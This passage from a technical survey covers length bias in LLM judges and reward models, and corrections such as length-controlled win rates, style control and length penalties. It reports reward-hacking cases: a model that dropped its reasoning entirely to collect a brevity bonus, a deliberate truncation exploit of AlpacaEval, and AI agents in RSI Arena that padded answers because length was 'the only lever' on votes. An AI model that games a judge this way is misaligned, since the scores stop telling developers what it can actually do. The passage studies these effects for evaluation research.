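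Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, tried three such penalties while training an experimental model for Indian languages against a judge. The first rewarded the shortest reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, but the judge's score still went up. The second set a target length and penalized reasoning above or below it. Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the model's score on AIME mathematics problems fell by more than 25 points. The third penalized only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit. They kept this one because it preserved answer quality without pulling the reasoning towards an artificial length.

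The first result is a particularly clear example of the additive shortcut. The judge never read the reasoning, so the model could shorten it and earn the full brevity bonus with no visible loss in quality. The loss appeared only on tasks that needed the reasoning.

None of these penalties applied to the answers, which grew longer. When a question called for a short phrase copied from a text, the trained model put the phrase into a full sentence, adding a median of 9 to 17 tokens. Its scores on such tasks fell by 24 to 38 points, although it found the right phrase about as often as before. These tasks use an F1 score, which rewards overlap with the expected answer and penalizes extra words. If the expected answer is "Chennai" and the model writes "She was born in Chennai", only one of its five words matches, so it scores 33 out of 100. Raj and colleagues later recovered most of the loss by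 training the model to imitate its earlier version.

The clearest case of a penalty that lowered accuracy comes from *Learning to Learn from Context* by Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026). They trained a Qwen3.6 model to use rules and facts from long documents, and a judge checked its answers against rubrics. Training made both the reasoning and the answers longer, and the model violated rubric criteria that prohibit made-up content about 2% more often. They then added a threshold penalty on reasoning length that began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. The table shows accuracy on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which an answer must satisfy every criterion to count as correct.

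| Training | Accuracy | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Without penalty | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| With penalty on reasoning | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

The model trained with the penalty scored 3.7 points lower than the one trained without it, and was slightly less accurate than it had been before reinforcement learning. With this many tasks, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so the first difference is fairly convincing but the second could be chance.

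The reasoning also shrank far more than the penalty required, to a median of half the threshold, possibly because reasoning length varies a lot from task to task. A model with a median near 8,000 tokens would often exceed the limit. Shortening all reasoning is a simple way to avoid that, but it also removes reasoning from tasks that were never close to the limit.

Answers still grew by 18% with the penalty, compared with 72% without it. Less reasoning may have given the model less to report. Wu and colleagues didn't test a penalty on the answers alone, which would have addressed the padding without restricting the reasoning. Goel and colleagues combined unlimited thinking with a limited plan, and their results suggest that this can work, although on a different task.

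An additive penalty on reasoning doesn't always make it collapse. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The reward combined the correctness of the answer, a judge's rubric score for the reasoning, and a bonus for brevity:

bonus = 1 − reasoning length / reference length

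The length of the reasoning reportedly stabilized. On one benchmark, the trained model reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the starting model, though the length penalty was only one part of the method.

Two features of that method probably kept the reasoning from disappearing. The judge read the reasoning and gave it credit, so removing it would have lowered the rubric score. Yu and colleagues also updated the rubric throughout training, dropping any criterion that every answer to a question passed or every answer failed. The remaining criteria always distinguished between some of the answers, so the answers less often differed only in length, the condition that makes the additive shortcut possible.

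### Asking for brevity in the feedback

In automated prompt optimization, a developer can encourage shorter answers through the written feedback instead of the score. In the prompt optimizer CROP, the feedback covers both the length and the quality of the answers, and a language model uses it to rewrite the prompt. The prompt itself may still get longer, as the HotPotQA prompt did.

Written feedback can point out that an answer repeats the question or ends with an unnecessary summary, while a length penalty lowers the score by the same amount for those words as for a useful warning of equal length. But written feedback doesn't specify how much the score should fall as an answer gets longer. If the optimizer still chooses between prompts only by a judge's score, and the judge prefers long answers, it may discard the prompts that followed the feedback.

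### Length rules in benchmarks

Some benchmarks include a length rule in their scoring. In WildBench, a 2024 benchmark of real users' questions, a judge decides whether one answer is much better than another, slightly better, or about equal. If the slightly better answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, WildBench counts the comparison as a tie. A much better answer still wins, regardless of its length.

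The rule is easy to understand and needs no regression, so one model's score doesn't depend on a pattern estimated from its other answers. It also applies where length bias does the most harm, in comparisons between answers of similar quality. But it doesn't penalize extra length below the threshold, so if the limit is 500 characters, an answer can be 499 characters longer than its rival and keep a narrow win. The rule also no longer applies if padding leads the judge to rate an answer much better instead of slightly better.

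## What happens when search runs against a corrected score

A correction can work well on ordinary answers and still fail when a search selects answers by the corrected score. The search can exploit whatever part of the length bias the correction missed, or increase other features that raise the judge's score. It can also make every answer so long that the data no longer show how length affects the score.

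### A correction that is slightly off

Suppose again that a judge's score is a draft's quality plus 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length. If a developer estimates the length effect as 0.25 points and subtracts that, longer drafts still get a bonus of 0.05 points per standard deviation. If the estimate is 0.4, they get a penalty of 0.1 points instead, and search then makes answers shorter.

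The table applies the earlier best-of-n formula to both cases. It gives the average number of extra words in the best of 16 drafts if length has a standard deviation of 100 words and is independent of quality.

| Standard deviation of quality | No correction | Subtracting 0.25 | Subtracting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 9 | −18 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 29 | −56 |
| 0.1 | 168 | 79 | −125 |
| 0 | 177 | 177 | −177 |

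When the drafts differ widely in quality, subtracting 0.25 prevents more than 80% of the growth. The benefit shrinks as the drafts become closer in quality and disappears once they are equally good. Only length then separates their scores, so the longest draft wins whether the leftover bonus is 0.05 or 0.3. Many rounds of search tend to push a model towards drafts of equal quality.

The slope can also change after a developer estimates it. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted Arena's style control to two rounds of human votes on chat models that AI agents had trained. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, so a correction fixed at the first value would have removed less than half of the length effect in the second round. The change could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (−0.04 to 0.37 and 0.24 to 0.56). The coefficients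 are also not directly comparable, because each is in units of its own round's spread. Style control estimates new coefficients for each set of votes, but a correction built into a reward usually stays the same throughout training.

### Features that travel with length

Long answers tend to have more lists, so a regression that includes only length will attribute some of the reward for lists to length. A small derivation shows what search can do with this. Suppose that

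score = quality + 0.3 × length + 0.2 × lists

with every feature in standard deviations, and that length and lists have a correlation of 0.5 but are unrelated to quality. A regression on length alone estimates a slope of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. Subtracting it gives

corrected score = quality − 0.1 × length + 0.2 × lists

This score is uncorrelated with length across the original answers, so a developer who checks for leftover length bias will find none. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will also be of ordinary length on average, but it will have about a quarter of a standard deviation more lists than a typical draft. A prompt optimizer could raise the score more by asking for bullet points in answers of the same length.

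In the regression on the first round of RSI Arena votes, lists had a coefficient of 0.29 and bold type 0.22, both larger than the coefficient for length. Correcting for length alone would have left the rewards for lists and bold type in place. Developers can add such features to the regression, as Arena does, but only if they know which ones to include.

Some weaknesses of judges have little to do with length or formatting. In a 2025 experiment by Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues, which Tsai and colleagues cite, giving the same non-answer to every prompt earned an LC win rate of 86.5% and a raw win rate of 76.9%. Tsai and colleagues conclude that a high LC win rate shows what the judge prefers, not quality in general.

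### When every answer is longer than the baseline's

AlpacaEval's regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's relatively long answers with its relatively short ones, so it needs some of each. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) identify this requirement as the positivity assumption of causal inference. They argue that if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether the assumption holds.

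The following example is a derivation from the regression formula, not a measured result. Suppose that the scaled length difference, d / s, is 1.5 for every instruction, that the instruction terms are zero, and that the judge prefers the model's answers 63% of the time. Since tanh(1.5) is 0.905 and logistic(0.54) is 63%, the model term θ and the length coefficient φ only have to satisfy

θ + 0.905 × φ = 0.54

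Many pairs of values do. The table shows two of them.

| Explanation | θ | φ | Predicted raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers win because they are long | 0 | 0.60 | 63% | 50% |
| The answers win because they are better | 0.54 | 0 | 63% | 63% |

Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, as does any mixture of the two. Adding more instructions wouldn't help distinguish them if the answers were longer by the same amount.

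A penalty on φ favours the second explanation, because that explanation allows φ to be zero. The LC win rate then equals the raw win rate. If the software penalized θ and φ equally, the fit would fall between the two explanations, with an LC win rate of about 57%. Dubois and colleagues added their penalty on φ so that the model term would explain the results first and the length term would explain only what remained. Under search, a model that always writes long answers therefore gets credit for wins that length may have caused.

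The example simplifies the scaling. Dubois and colleagues divide the length differences by their standard deviation but don't subtract their average, so the scaled differences always have a standard deviation of 1 and can't all be 1.5. If they average 1.5 and follow a normal distribution, about 54 of the 805 answers are still shorter than the baseline's, which helps the regression separate the two explanations. If they average 3, only about one answer is shorter. For answers within two standard deviations of that average, tanh lies between 0.76 and 1, so the length term is nearly constant and the two explanations become very hard to tell apart.

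A developer can look for this problem by counting how many answers are shorter than the baseline's. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when the data lack them. But a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

### What happened with very long answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected a positivity failure in one of their own results. They trained Llama 3 8B in 20 ways and compared the LC win rate with MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than before, and its LC win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best MixEval-Hard score rose by only 2.5. Another version, trained on small revisions of its own answers, wrote 520 more characters per answer, and gained only 5.1 points on the LC win rate but 7.7 on MixEval-Hard.

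The two benchmarks test different abilities, so this disagreement alone doesn't prove that the correction failed. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say a positivity failure is possible but didn't test for one. Extreme length didn't guarantee a good score. Two of their models wrote over 10,000 extra characters per answer, and one gained 1.9 points in LC win rate while the other lost 22.3.

Tsai and colleagues compared training methods by removing or changing parts of their procedure, in which GPT-4o rates a model's answers alongside its own. They tested each resulting version of Llama 3.1 8B against the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

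| Version | Average characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 5,324 | 64.2% | 69.5% |
| Only pairs won by GPT-4o's answer | 4,802 | 60.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's answer always marked as better | 3,207 | 66.8% | 50.3% |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 2,648 | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 2,489 | 67.5% | 50.1% |

The correction lowered the win rates of the three versions with the shortest answers by 11 to 17 points, lowered the second longest's only slightly, and raised the longest's by 5 points. The full procedure ranked fourth of five by raw win rate but led by more than 9 points on LC win rate, so someone using LC win rate to choose a training method would have picked the one with the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the full procedure's advantage depends on a length adjustment they haven't validated for answers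 this long.

A few runaway answers might explain the pattern. In Tsai and colleagues' main Llama run, about 5% of the answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, and the average length was 3,786 characters, well above the median of 2,796. If such answers tend to lose, the correction will raise the model's score, as it may have done for their DPO-trained model.

Runaway answers also inflate the standard deviation used to scale length differences. If 95% of a model's answers are 800 characters longer than the baseline's and 5% are 15,000 characters longer, the standard deviation is about 3,100 characters. The scaled difference for a typical answer is then only 0.26, so the correction hardly affects it unless φ is large.

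### Cutting bad answers short

Dubois and colleagues tested a deliberate way to exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9% when the length coefficient wasn't penalized.

In the regression's data, very short answers almost always lost and answers as long as the baseline's won. The regression therefore estimated a large benefit from length and predicted that the model would win far more often if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. This prediction was wrong because the missing text would not have been as good as the few answers left intact.

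The penalty lowered the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, so it only partly solved the problem. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty hardly changed the scores of ordinary models.

The simpler corrections gave mixed results on the same test. The length-normalized win rate was only 3.6 points above the raw win rate, while the LC win rate was 8.5 points above it. The length-balanced win rate was 40.8 points above the raw win rate, because a few good answers can determine half of that score.

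A smaller φ moves the LC win rate towards the raw win rate. This helps when someone truncates bad answers, because the raw win rate already reflects how bad they are. It does harm when all the answers are too long, because the raw win rate still includes the reward for length. Increasing the penalty on φ would therefore protect more against truncation and less against padding.

### Searching for the best length

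*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows how much a model can gain on the LC win rate from its choice of length alone. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then gave it a limit for each AlpacaEval instruction. They multiplied all the limits by a series of factors and calculated the ordinary LC win rate for each factor. With the same weights, the model's LC win rate varied from 23% to 29%. The original Llama 3 8B had scored 22.9%. At its best setting, the trained model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a stronger model.

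This search adjusts only one setting, but it is one of the closest tests of direct optimization against the LC win rate, since the researchers could pick the length with the highest score. Without human ratings at each length, we can't tell how much of the six-point range reflects real differences in quality.

### Stating the length in the task

The same researchers argue that the answer to a request such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" has no single right length. They propose putting a word limit in the instruction instead of correcting the score afterwards.

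Their version of AlpacaEval keeps 802 of the 805 instructions, leaving out three that already had a length requirement. For each instruction, they collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. The shortest of the three became the baseline answer, and its word count became the limit. An evaluated model that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise the judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

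This removes the incentive to write more than the baseline, because a longer answer can't win. A judge with a length bias may still favour answers that use the whole allowance, and a model can still pack too much into it, as seems to have happened with Goel and colleagues' research plans. But a model that gains by keeping to the limit is at least following the instruction.

The automatic loss also changes what the win rate measures.

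| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

The last column divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit. Llama 3 70B had the highest overall win rate because it usually kept to the limit, but GPT-4 Turbo had the highest win rate among answers that complied. The comparison isn't exact, since the models complied on different instructions. The paper reports the share of violations next to the win rate, so readers can distinguish compliance with the limit from answer quality.

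Training on existing preference data with added word limits can greatly improve compliance. In this data, a previously preferred answer becomes the worse one if it breaks the limit. After ordinary DPO training, Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit on 65.8% of instructions and won 4.6% of comparisons. With the added data, it exceeded the limit on 7.1% and won 13.6%. On the standard AlpacaEval, which has no word limits, the model trained with the added data had an LC win rate of 15.4%, compared with 13.1% after ordinary DPO.

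### Retraining models on human votes

RSI Arena is a larger test of whether a corrected rating can separate real improvement from longer answers. Ten AI agents each trained a chat assistant from the same NVIDIA base model. People then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written them. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues rated the assistants with and without style control and included NVIDIA's own assistant in both rounds as a reference.

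The agents worked from the votes rather than the style-controlled rating, so they were searching against uncorrected human preferences. The table shows how many rating points separated five of the assistants from NVIDIA's before and after retraining.

| Agent | Median tokens per answer | Gap without style control | Gap with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | −386 → −81 | −207 → −35 |
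| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | −199 → −102 | −92 → −24 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | −246 → −155 | −160 → −62 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −220 → −205 | −112 → −125 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | −21 → −93 | +1 → +7 |

DeepSeek's assistant gained 305 points without style control and 172 with it, so more than half of the gain remained after the correction. Some of the improvement looks real. In the first round, about a fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, often too short to be useful. After retraining, its score on a set of programming problems rose from 14.9% to 26.9%, and it helped less with harmful requests.

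Step's assistant also gained 98 points with style control, although its answers stayed about the same length. Kimi's assistant wrote longer answers, and its uncorrected rating rose slightly, but its corrected rating fell.

MiniMax's assistant shows the risk of relying on the corrected rating alone. It gained 68 points with style control but lost 18 points on Huang and colleagues' overall measure of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software required. On a test of harmful requests, its score for giving harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Across the ten assistants, changes in the style-controlled gap were not clearly related to changes in benchmark progress.

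Some agents deliberately tried to produce longer answers. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and it changed its system prompt and training data to encourage longer answers. Another chose prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that it measured to be about as good as answer length at predicting the votes.

Two models can have equal style-controlled ratings even when people prefer one of them. Astra's assistant and NVIDIA's were level after the correction, but in 65 direct comparisons, voters chose NVIDIA's 39 times and Astra's 18 times. These voters saw the style differences that the corrected rating adjusts for.

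Eight of the ten agents narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's assistant with style control, but these results aren't independent. The 95% interval for that assistant's first-round rating ran from 990 to 1,200, and an error in that rating would shift all ten gaps together. The agents also had extra training time, so the votes may not have caused the gains.

### Controlling length during training

A length adjustment inside the reward can affect answers that it doesn't target. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. The average is 0.63, so group-based training encourages the third answer. If the first answer then gets a bonus of 0.05 for being short, the average rises to 0.6425, and training discourages the third answer even though its own score hasn't changed.

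*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of reversal occurs with GR3, the multiplicative penalty that worked well in Li and colleagues' experiments. On stored groups of answers with graded rewards, GR3 reversed the direction of training for 11.73% of the answers. When Weng and colleagues converted the same rewards to pass or fail, GR3 reversed it for 0.30%.

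Their own method, QGLAS, first selects which answers to encourage based on quality alone, then gives an extra boost to those shorter than the average encouraged answer. The boost is larger when the encouraged answers are close in quality. Because length doesn't affect which answers are encouraged, the method never rewards a bad answer for being short or discourages a good one for being long.

Two models were trained with a Skywork reward model and tested on three benchmarks. GPT-4.1 judged the models' creative writing and their answers to difficult chat questions. On the third benchmark, IFBench, a program checked whether answers followed precise instructions.

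| Model and training | Average score | Average tokens | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 20.5 | 3,792 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, no length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, none | 43.0 | 6,571 | 53.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no length control | 60.3 | 7,199 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, GR3 | 55.1 | 4,780 | 36.6 |
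| GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS | 60.0 | 4,904 | 39.0 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the average gain from training while using about 32% fewer tokens than training without length control. The token counts include hidden reasoning, so they don't measure how much shorter the answers themselves became.

Training, however, lowered both models' scores on IFBench, the only benchmark that didn't rely on a judge, and GLM lost 13 points even without length control. All of the average gain came from the two sets that GPT-4.1 judged. Length control solved the problem it was meant to solve, but the reward apparently also gave too little weight to following instructions, which length control couldn't correct.

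Raj and colleagues have better evidence of gains outside the judge's own scores. They trained their model for Indian languages by having a judge compare pairs of answers, with a limit on excessive reasoning. Accuracy rose by 13.2 points on programming problems and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and neither test depends on a judge's preferences. To limit how far the model drifted, they evaluated the version from training step 20, although the judge scored another version higher. The model's answers still became wordier.

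### Checking the results with people or at equal length

Human comparisons can show whether a higher score reflects something people want. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) includes a blind test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after reinforcement learning. On 50 prompts from real users, people preferred its answers at least 60% of the time to those of Llama 3.1 70B and to those of a similarly trained model that didn't reason before answering. With so few prompts, a 60% win rate is weak evidence, since chance would produce 30 or more wins out of 50 about one time in ten.

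The test also doesn't rule out an effect of length. When asked for places to visit, the 70B model gave a plain list with six to eight words on each, while the smaller models gave much more detail. People sometimes preferred short answers, for example in mathematics, but overall brevity counted against the larger model. Here the extra detail may have been useful, and a correction that removed all credit for it would have produced scores that didn't match the readers' preferences.

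*reWordBench* (2025) trained a reward model to be more robust to changes in its inputs, then tested whether it chose better answers or just longer ones. The test controlled length more strictly, comparing the new model's choices with an ordinary reward model's only when their lengths differed by at most three tokens. A Llama 3 70B judge preferred the new model's choices 58% and 57% of the time in two best-of-n tests. After fine-tuning on selected answers, the figure was 52%.

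At most a few tokens of extra text could have influenced these verdicts, so length can't explain the two best-of-n results. With only 100 to 250 pairs in each test, the 52% is too close to even to show an improvement. The check also makes it easy to notice when there is too little data to draw a conclusion, because few pairs remain if a search has made nearly all the answers longer.
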